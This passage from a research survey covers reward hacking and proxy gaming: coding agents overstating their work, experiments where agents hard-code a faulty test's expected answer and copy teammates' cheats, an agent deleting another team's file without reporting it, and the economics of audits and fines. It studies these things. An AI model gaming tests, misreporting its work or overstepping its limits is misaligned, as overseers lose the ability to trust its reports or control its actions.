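Tang and colleagues report that false accounts of the agent's own work made up a growing share of the complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints per user message fell. They suggest that training rewards working code and answers that look complete, which are easier to measure than an honest summary. This is plausible, but the trend only weakly supports it. When they analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either. False accounts are more common in command-line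 sessions, which make up more of the later data, so the shift toward those sessions may explain some of the increase.

Neither study observed a reward for misreporting. A coding agent gets no reward when a user believes its summary, and any reward that shaped its behavior came earlier, in training that outsiders don't see. The logs can show that agents overstate their work, but not that they do so because it was rewarded.

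Asking an AI agent whether it cheated produces another unreliable self-report. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models computer-security tests, and all five took shortcuts that the rules banned. When asked afterwards, the models said their actions were wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some of those answers may have been sincere misjudgements of the rules. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by a researcher named Thaman that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, in which the model often seemed to treat the exploit as a legitimate solution. A model that reasons this way could use an exploit knowingly and still deny cheating without contradicting its own reasoning.

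### Cheating to pass an automated check

Experiments can rule out honest error more firmly than logs can, by giving agents a task that nobody can complete honestly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments of this kind with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing special cases for them, and told an agent that could not finish to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, typically with code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

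Code like this is rarely written by accident, and the AI reviewers of suspicious submissions did not count general formulas that happened to fit the tests. The behavior Vaid measured was therefore close to deliberate, but it was proxy gaming rather than misreporting in words. The agents made a check give a false result, and most of the experiments did not examine what the agents said about it.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. 30 out of 68 agents cheated when given an added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents in teams that did not get the sentence, and had no earlier work to look at, cheated in 4 cases out of 68. The sentence stated the payout rule but did not change the task or the prohibition.

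Teammates' example had the largest effect. Agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Adding a label to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it accepted only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated, although the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

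Unlike the agents, people in the die-roll experiments were hardly influenced by what they thought others did. Abeler and colleagues shifted participants' beliefs by more than 20 percentage points about how often others claimed the high number, but the participants' own reports hardly changed. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because anyone knows how to claim a six, while an agent facing a faulty test has to work out how to beat it. A teammate's cheat shows the agent how to do this and also suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid thinks both matter, since agents copied rejected cheats, which show only the method, but copied accepted ones much more.

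Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, 30 per cent of agents were cheating three rounds after a single cheater was planted. When honest agents posted warnings, the figure was 12 per cent.

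Cheating carried over to new work only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results provide little evidence of how often such a chain would start in ordinary use.

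Models differed widely in how often they cheated. When the file contained one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent for the older gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Those reports also show that the honest option was available to any agent that could recognise the problem.

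The security company Gray Swan has tested more models and more kinds of cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same month, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

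Gray Swan counts both tampering with a scorer and overstepping a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. A low score is therefore evidence of good behaviour in general, but only indirect evidence of honest reporting. The ranking also doesn't establish a fixed difference between the companies' models. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, the reverse of the order in Vaid's own experiments.

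Most of these measurements also depend on an AI judge, which can be wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids the judge by planting exploits in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable, but only for the planted exploits. The UK's AI Security Institute relied on an automated monitor and therefore treats its cheating figures as lower bounds.

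### Training on the model's own agreement

In all these cases, the reward came from outside the agent. Some training methods instead reward a model for how confident it is or how well its answers agree with one another. Developers like these methods because they need no answer key, but they also make the reward entirely self-reported, since it is computed only from the model's own output.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models on mathematics problems this way. For each problem, the model wrote many solutions, and the most common final answer stood in for the correct one. Each solution then earned a reward if it ended in that answer. With many solutions per problem, the average reward is roughly

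p = the share of solutions that give the most common answer

and the truth does not appear in it at all.

Training a model to repeat its own most common answer can still work for a while. If the model solves a problem correctly in 60 per cent of its attempts, its most common answer is the right one, and training pushes its accuracy towards 100 per cent. Training entrenches the mistake on problems where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. The model improves overall as long as there are more problems of the first kind, and at first the improvement rivalled that from training with the correct answers.

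But a model can earn a higher reward by giving the same answer to every problem. It then always agrees with itself and gets the full reward of 1, where the 60-per-cent model gets 0.6. When Shafayat and colleagues continued the training for long enough, the model began to do this, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward stayed near the maximum. Two agents rewarded for matching reports can likewise both say ten, and here the two agents are copies of the same model.

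Stopping training early, using easier problems, or taking the most common answers from an earlier version of the model and keeping them fixed could delay or prevent the collapse. Fixing the answers works because the model can no longer change the standard by changing its own answers, although any mistakes in the fixed answers remain.

Freezing the standard doesn't always help. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for confidence, measured by how sharply its predictions favoured particular next words. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by adding a second problem, one it had already solved, to the end of its answer. This raised the average confidence of the whole text, but accuracy on the original problems fell. The trick did not appear when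 the scorer changed along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues had left nothing to inflate because they froze the answers themselves, rather than a scoring function that the model could still learn to exploit.

Neither result requires an intention to deceive. A model that answers every question with the same number may have no belief about the right answer that its report could contradict, and in that sense it isn't misreporting.

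## What happens to the real goal when the proxy is pushed hard

A proxy can fail even when nobody lies about it. Suppose a principal tests a group of applicants and hires whoever scores highest. Nobody cheats, and the principal records every score correctly. But a score also reflects things other than ability, such as luck with the questions, so the top scorer may not be the best applicant. In symbols,

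M = G + X

where G is the goal (ability), M is the proxy (the score), and X is the error, which is whatever separates the two.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose ability and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 for ability and s² for error. An applicant who scores t then has an expected ability of

t/(1 + s²)

With s² = 1, that is half the score, as with the miscounted tasks in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. With s² = 9, it is only a tenth, so a score of 4 suggests an ability of 0.4. The table shows the effect on a principal who hires the top scorer from increasingly large groups.

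| Number of applicants | Ability of the person hired, perfect test | With s² = 1 | With s² = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

A larger search selects an applicant with higher ability in every column, even when the error has nine times the variance of ability. But the gap between the applicant's score and ability also grows. With s² = 9, the top scorer among a million applicants has a score of about 15.4 and an ability of about 1.5.

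*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same formula for a normally distributed goal, whether the error is also normal or confined to a narrow range. Under this formula, the goal never falls as the proxy rises. The goal did fall in the experiments, so something the formula leaves out must have caused the drop.

### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether more selection keeps helping depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, while errors that follow a power law are heavy-tailed.

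Suppose half of projects are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The principal sees only each project's value plus an independent error, and funds the projects that score above a cut-off. The table shows the share of funded projects that are worth 1 under three kinds of error: a normal error with variance 1, an error that exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x⁴ (for x ≥ 1).

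| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 94% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

A good project needs an error above 9 to pass a cut-off of 10, while a worthless one needs an error above 10. If errors are normal, one above 9 is roughly 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly everything that passes is good. If errors follow a power law, the ratio is only 1.5, so being good hardly helps a project pass, and even a very strict principal does little better than a coin toss.

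*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both outcomes for a goal and an error that are independent. In one theorem, the goal has a finite average and no upper limit, and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential. The expected goal among the selected cases then grows without limit as the cut-off rises. In the other, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) and extreme values of the goal are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal among the selected cases then returns to its average over all cases, so selection brings no improvement.

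El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine what happens on the way to that limit. They first consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an independent error. If the error is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off, as in the middle column. If the error follows a power law with finite variance, the expected goal rises and then falls back to where it started. When the goal also follows a power law, the proxy is an almost perfect guide to it among the top scores if the error has the thinner tail, but the two are negatively correlated there if the error's tail is sufficiently thicker.

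The correlation can be negative even when the error is independent of the goal. Power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a lot, and by more the higher the threshold is. A worthless project needs a larger error to pass than a good one does, so its error tends to overshoot by more. In the example with a cut-off of 10, the worthless projects that pass score 13.3 on average and the good ones 13.0, so among projects that pass, a higher score is slight evidence that a project is worthless.

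El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. The fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before any selection. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 supports picking no fewer than the top 14 per cent, and picking the top 1 per cent safely takes a correlation of 0.99995.

### Errors linked to the goal

The calculations so far assume that good and bad cases get the same kind of error. Applicants with little ability may instead put more time into test technique, which gives them larger positive errors. Let c be the covariance between ability and error, so that a negative c means weaker applicants get more help from the error. If both are still normal, the expected ability at a score of t becomes

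t(1 + c)/(1 + s² + 2c)

With s² = 9 and c = −2, this is −t/6, so an applicant who scores 6 is on average worse than a typical applicant. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same ratio but assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the ratio always positive. Under normal distributions, then, the goal falls as the score rises only if the error varies more than the goal. Because the slope is the same at every score, the principal could already see in ordinary data that higher scorers are worse on average.

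Some links between the goal and the proxy's error appear only when selection is severe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common at lower levels. As the cut-off on the proxy rises, the expected value of the goal among the selected cases falls without limit. A principal who checked only the average and spread of the errors would not detect the problem.

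Heavier tails in the error aren't always worse when the goal and the error are linked. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the error has a power-law tail and is largest in cases where the goal is near its minimum of zero. Doubling a high cut-off divides the expected goal by 4 when extreme errors are relatively common and by 16 when they are rarer, because the rarer errors occur almost only in the worst cases.

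Kwa and colleagues give an example in which both the goal and the error have light tails. The goal is normal with variance 1. The error has a variance of 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. They state that the expected goal returns to zero under extreme selection, but it should level off at 1, because nearly every very high score comes from the noisy middle range, and cases close to 1 need the smallest error to reach such a score. The example still supports their point that a light-tailed error that averages zero can stop the goal from growing.

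*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a policy conclusion from these theorems and adds no new ones. Nobody can write a formula for what people want from a general-purpose AI system. The error is the difference between the proxy and that goal, so nobody can know the tail of the error's distribution or say in advance at what point further optimisation will start to do harm. The paper concludes that developers need to limit how hard they optimise.

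The argument about the tail is convincing, but Maier and colleagues also call the harmful regime a plausible default, which the theorems do not show. They establish what follows from a given kind of error, not how often each kind occurs. A principal who can measure the goal on a small sample can also watch for the turning point during training, without having predicted it. Capping the score is less reliable. Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward, which does stop a few extreme scores from dominating. But the error is the score minus the goal, so it is still as large as the harm when a disastrous outcome gets an ordinary score.

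*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about limits by a different argument. It considers settings where random behaviour is harmless but steering the world towards an arbitrary objective almost always ends badly. One example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid, where an incompetent agent would do no harm because it would struggle to get any change accepted. The paper proves that, in such settings, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based proxy tends towards catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about the true goal. With the right limit on its capability, the same agent produces valuable outcomes. The result depends on the assumption about the setting, which is hard to check for any real system.

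### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A designer might look for a proxy that leaves nothing to exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when that is possible in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) by trying to increase a reward. They call a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

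Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy can also safely ignore small differences in the rooms' values, but not large ones. Rewarding each room with 1 works when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It fails if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy then ranks cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

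Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can choose its actions at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten scores only 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if all randomised policies are available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

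The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any pair in the wrong order, even a pair that would never come up in training. The noisy test above is hackable in this sense, since some applicants with higher scores have less ability, yet selecting on it always raises expected ability. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what a principal cares about. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

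### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Optimising a hackable proxy often increases the true reward for a while before reducing it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat walls, and a reward function is a direction in that space. The directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by an angle θ.

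For example, an agent has up to six hours to divide between tasks A and B. The proxy gives 2 points per hour on A and 1 on B, while the true values are 1 and 2, which makes θ about 37 degrees. Training starts with no work on either task and moves in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage of training | Hours on A | Hours on B | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
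| The hours run out | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Fully optimised | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

While there are spare hours, the agent does more of both tasks, and both rewards rise. Once the hours run out, the agent has hit a wall and can raise the proxy reward only by moving along it, shifting hours from B to A. Each swap adds a point of proxy reward and loses a point of true reward. In general, the true reward rises at first whenever θ is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the walls. Each time the agent hits another wall, it changes direction, and the true reward may start to fall.

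Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this, which requires an upper bound on θ. Before each step, the designer divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy would move, and stops if the result is less than sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, that threshold is 0.6 × √5, or about 1.34. The proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit of distance in the first stretch, so training continues. It would rise by only 0.71 in the second, so training stops with the true reward at its peak of 8.

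The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the angle θ. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping there would have lost 2 of a possible 12 points with no benefit. If the designer's bound on θ is too small, the rule may offer no protection.

The true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 simulated runs on small grids, trees and random environments. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but runs that used it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. Many designers would prefer an occasional drop to that loss. The 19.3 per cent comes from randomly drawn rewards in toy environments, so it is weak evidence of how often training a large model goes wrong.

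### Over-optimisation curves in language models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the expense of human judges, the researchers let a large "gold" reward model stand in for them. Smaller proxy models learned from its judgements, and the researchers then optimised a language model against these proxies. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model, and used its square root, d. In best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the gold score followed

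d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The formula, fitted on samples of up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d), which falls more slowly.

Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the model for moving away from the original had about the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

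Kwa and colleagues show why a penalty on KL divergence cannot be a general safeguard. Suppose a model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x⁴. If the model changes so that one output in 100 earns a reward above 1,000, instead of one in a trillion, its average reward rises by about 13 at a KL divergence of 0.22. If instead one output in 100,000 earns a reward above a million, the average rises by about as much, but the KL divergence is only 0.0004. The penalty is then tiny, and performance on the true goal barely improves because nearly all the outputs stay the same.

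Heavy tails do not seem to explain the curves, however. When Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for extreme inputs found nothing dramatic. They suspect that the errors depend on the goal, so that the answers a reward model overrates most are also bad answers. Heavy tails remain possible, because sampling can easily miss a rare extreme.

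Work from 2026 has made the role of data much clearer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M here is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Optimisation beyond about log M therefore buys nothing and risks a decline. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the safe amount. They prove the bound for answers whose true rewards are independent and normal, then test the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by just 40 per cent. In the main test, this form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line. Plain log M did almost as well at 99.0 per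 cent, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. As in the earlier study, the "true" reward was another model's opinion.

Recent work also suggests that the true reward may not follow a single typical curve as the proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Optimising a proxy does no harm if it overstates the true reward of every answer by the same amount, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

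In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, accuracy appears to have fallen from the start. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers had grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

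Updating the proxy during training may not be enough to prevent this. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores. Each update brought the proxy back into line with the expert, but the language model over-optimised it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was less prone to over-optimisation.

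### When effort moves to the measured task

In the six-hour example, the proxy undervalued task B. Other proxies often leave a task out altogether because nobody can measure it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model this problem and explain why a principal may do best with weak incentives, or none, even when it has an accurate measure of part of the job.

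Suppose an agent produces x units of work that the principal can measure, such as finished garments, and y units that it cannot, such as careful stitching. The agent takes satisfaction worth $6 in each unit of either, and the effort costs the agent

x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2

The last term means that doing more of one task makes the other more tiring. If the principal pays b dollars per measured unit, the agent's best choice, for rates up to $6, is

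x = 4 + 4b/3 and y = 4 − 2b/3

Each extra dollar adds one and a third measured units and removes two-thirds of an unmeasured one. In this example, a measured unit is worth $4 to the principal. The last two columns show the total value of the work, before subtracting pay, for two possible values of an unmeasured unit.

| Payment per measured unit | Measured units | Unmeasured units | Total value if an unmeasured unit is worth $2 | Total value if it is worth $12 |
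|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $24 | $64 |
| $3 | 8 | 2 | $36 | $56 |
| $6 | 12 | 0 | $48 | $48 |

The incentive is effective when the unmeasured work matters little, but if that work matters a lot, the principal pays more and gets less value, even though every number it sees is accurate and rising.

Suppose again that the principal adjusts a fixed salary so that it ends up bearing the agent's costs. If an unmeasured unit is worth u dollars, the best rate is 4 − u/2 dollars, which is $3 when u is 2 and zero when u is 8. If u is above 8, the principal would ideally charge the agent for measured output, but should pay a flat wage if it can't. In Holmström and Milgrom's full model, a positive rate should be even lower if the agent dislikes risk and the measure is noisy. But if doing one task made the other easier, the last term in the cost would be negative, and the principal should pay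 more than $4.

In their starkest case, time on the two tasks is interchangeable to the agent. An agent who is content to work eight hours for a fixed wage will divide them however the principal asks. But if the principal pays anything extra for the measured task, however little, the agent will spend all eight hours on it. If the measured work is worthless without the other task, a fixed wage is best. The principal can also split the job, giving one person strong incentives for the measured work and paying another a salary for the rest.

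The case for a flat wage depends on the $6 of satisfaction. Without it, the agent would do no work for a flat wage and would never do unmeasured work, so the principal would lose nothing by paying for the work it can measure.

Testing the model requires data on the task that the employer doesn't measure. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) collected such data in a field experiment in Chinese factories, reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*. They offered workers a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Among workers whose base pay was a flat wage, the bonus raised quantity and lowered quality. Among those who already earned a piece rate, the fall in quality was not statistically significant. These workers already had a reason to favour quantity, so the bonus changed their incentives less.

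## Checks, fines and independent measurement

The inspectors in the Chinese factories checked quality only for research. A principal can also use inspections to make lying unprofitable. Because each inspection costs money, the principal wants to know how few it can run and how harsh the penalties must then be.

### How large a fine must be

Suppose a lie gains the agent g and the principal catches it with probability p. An agent who gets caught returns g and pays a fine F. On average, the lie brings in (1 − p)g and costs pF, so it doesn't pay if

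F ≥ g(1 − p)/p

If a lie gains the agent g = $100 and the probability of catching it is p = 0.05, the fine must be at least $1,900. An agent who tells 20 such lies gets away with 19 on average and gains $1,900, which the fine for the twentieth cancels. If the principal catches only one lie in 40, the fine must be at least $3,900. The same calculation applies to a tax return, an expense claim or an AI company's count of the tokens (word fragments) it bills to a customer.

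In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) analysed two choices the state makes in enforcing the law. It chooses how much to spend on police and courts, which determines how likely an offender is to be convicted, and it chooses the size and form of the punishment. According to the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics, Becker concluded that there is an optimal amount of crime, at which society's total loss is smallest. Similarly, a principal may lose less by tolerating some false reports than by paying to prevent them.

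Checks take time and a larger fine costs almost nothing to announce, which seems to favour very rare checks with enormous fines. But a fine deters only if the agent can pay it. If the agent can pay at most L on top of returning the gain, the principal must catch lies with a probability of at least

p = g/(g + L)

With g = $100 and L = $500, that is one in six. At the old rate of one in 20, an agent facing a $500 fine would still gain $70 on average from each lie. For an AI system in training, the fine is a deduction from reward, and the developer can make it as large as it likes. But the system learns about the fine only by incurring it, and a fine applied to one lie in 100,000 may never occur during training.

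Large fines also make mistakes expensive. Suppose the principal wrongly fines an honest agent with probability e. An honest agent then loses eF on average, and the fine has to be at least g(1 − p)/(p − e). With p = 0.05 and e = 0.01, the minimum fine rises from $1,900 to $2,375, and an honest agent loses about $24 on average. If e is as high as p, no fine works, because a liar is no more likely to be fined than an honest agent.

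The fine should also increase with the number of tasks falsely claimed. At $10 per claimed task and one check in five, a fine of $160 is just enough to deter an agent who finished six tasks from claiming ten. An agent who finished two and claims ten gains $80 if it isn't checked, so the same fine leaves that agent $32 ahead on average. Charging $40 for each false task deters both. The principal should also be careful about publicising the cheating it catches, since AI agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that an audit had already penalised.

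### Which reports to check

Checking every kind of report at the same rate wastes money, because agents have no reason to falsify some kinds. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered parties with random incomes that others can observe only by paying a verification cost. When one party owes the other money out of this income, the optimal contract requires checks only on reports of low income, and all unchecked reports lead to the same payment.

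For example, a lender finances a project whose income is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200, and the borrower owes $100. A borrower who reports at least $100 pays the $100, and the lender doesn't check. If the borrower reports less, the lender spends $20 inspecting the accounts and takes whatever income it finds, up to $100. A borrower who earned $150 gains nothing by reporting $60, because the inspection would reveal the $150 and the lender would take $100 anyway.

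The payment has to be the same for all unchecked reports. If an unchecked report of $150 cost the borrower $110 and an unchecked report of $120 cost $90, anyone who earned $150 would report $120. The result is an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the inspection. Townsend offered the model partly to explain why such simple debt exists. In the example, the lender inspects half the time, so it spends $10 on average instead of the $20 it would spend checking every report. It collects $75 on average and keeps $65 after inspections.

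This is almost the reverse of Lacker and Weinberg's contract, which prevents falsification by treating low incomes alike, without any checks. In their model, falsifying is expensive for the agent, whereas here a false report costs nothing to make and the principal pays to expose it.

The lender checks every low report, whereas Becker's state would check a few at random and fine the liars. Random checks would fail here because some borrowers have nothing left to lose. A borrower who earned exactly $100 keeps nothing after paying honestly. If he reports zero and is caught, he loses the same $100, so any chance of escaping the check makes lying worthwhile. In the formula, L is zero, so p must be one.

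When agents want to report high numbers instead of low ones, the principal should check the highest claims. In the ten-task example, the principal could pay $60 to anyone who claims six or fewer, without checking, and verify every higher claim before paying $10 per finished task. No agent would then gain by lying. But an agent who expects to finish fewer than six tasks would have no financial reason to finish any, so the scheme reduces checking but also weakens the incentive to work.

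### Lies that no fine can reach

Agents differ in how much they gain from the same lie and in how easily the principal can catch them. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out the smallest penalties that deter lying when agents differ in these ways. An insurer covers businesses that let AI agents take risky actions, such as issuing refunds, and charges them for each action. It charges more for unreliable models, so a business may declare a reliable model and run a worse one. The insurer compares the running model's record of failures and destructive attempts with the record it expects from the declared model, and penalises a mismatch.

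For each declaration r, the smallest penalty that makes honesty the best choice is

κ(r) = the largest value of Δ/q among the models that a business might pass off as r

where Δ is the gain from passing off that model and q is the chance that the insurer notices. In Chen's example, a business issues $1,000 in refunds. The charges are $500 if the insurer believes the model is reliable and $700 if it knows the truth, so the lie saves $200. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must be at least $200/0.3, or about $667. This is higher than the formula for F would give because the business keeps the $200 when it gets caught. If it also had to return the $200, a fine of $467 would be enough.

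The lie with the largest gain doesn't necessarily require the largest penalty. If passing off another model saved only $100 but the insurer noticed one time in ten, the penalty for that declaration would have to be $1,000. A premium discount for reliable models also adds to the gain. With a $50 discount, the lie in the example saves $250 and requires a penalty of $833.

With these penalties, honesty is a dominant strategy, although at exactly $667 the business expects to do equally well by lying. No finite penalty can deter a profitable lie that has no chance of being detected (q = 0). Chen lists three options for that case: improve the checks, stop offering the declaration that invites the lie, or accept that some agents will lie.

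Honesty is dominant here because the chance of detection doesn't depend on what anyone else reports, but in practice it often does. Suppose an inspector has time to investigate only five suspicious reports, and each of 100 agents can gain $100 by lying. A liar who is caught loses that gain and pays a fine of at most $500. A lone liar is always caught, but if all 100 lie, each has only a 5 per cent chance of being caught and gains $70 on average even at the maximum fine. Universal honesty and universal lying are therefore both equilibria. Checking 17 of the 100 reports at random would make honesty dominant again, but would cost more.

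An agent can also avoid a check by failing to submit a usable report. Chen found that one model, Kimi-K2.5, sent badly formatted requests about 36 per cent of the time in one set of tests. An insurer's system cannot price such a request, so it might treat it as harmless and charge nothing. Chen calculates that a business using a reliable model loses about $5,780 per attempted action, because the charges exceed the value of the work. If the model's requests always fail, the business loses only $500. A fee of about $5,280 per failed request would remove this advantage. The figures depend on assumed business values and very cautious charges, but the loophole exists wherever a missing report costs less than an honest one.

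### Several checks at once

When one check misses too much, a principal can add others. Suppose each of K checks catches a lie with probability s, independently of the rest. A lie then escapes all of them with probability

(1 − s)^K

Three independent checks that each catch half of all lies together miss one lie in eight, the product of their miss rates. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a design for managing long-lived AI assistants, uses this product as an upper bound on the gaming rate, the share of claimed successes that are false. The bound assumes that the penalty for a detected lie at least cancels the gain from lying.

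False claims that escape the three checks stay below one in eight of all claims made. Their share of the claims the principal accepts can be higher, because it also depends on how often the agent lies. Suppose an agent finishes 20 of 100 tasks and claims all 100. The checks let through ten of the 80 false claims, so the principal accepts 30 claims, a third of which are false.

Independence matters more. Suppose each check still catches half of all lies, but a fifth of lies are invisible to every check, perhaps because the reviewers all read the agent's summary instead of the files. Each check then catches 62.5 per cent of the visible lies, and the share of all lies that escape after K checks is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^K.

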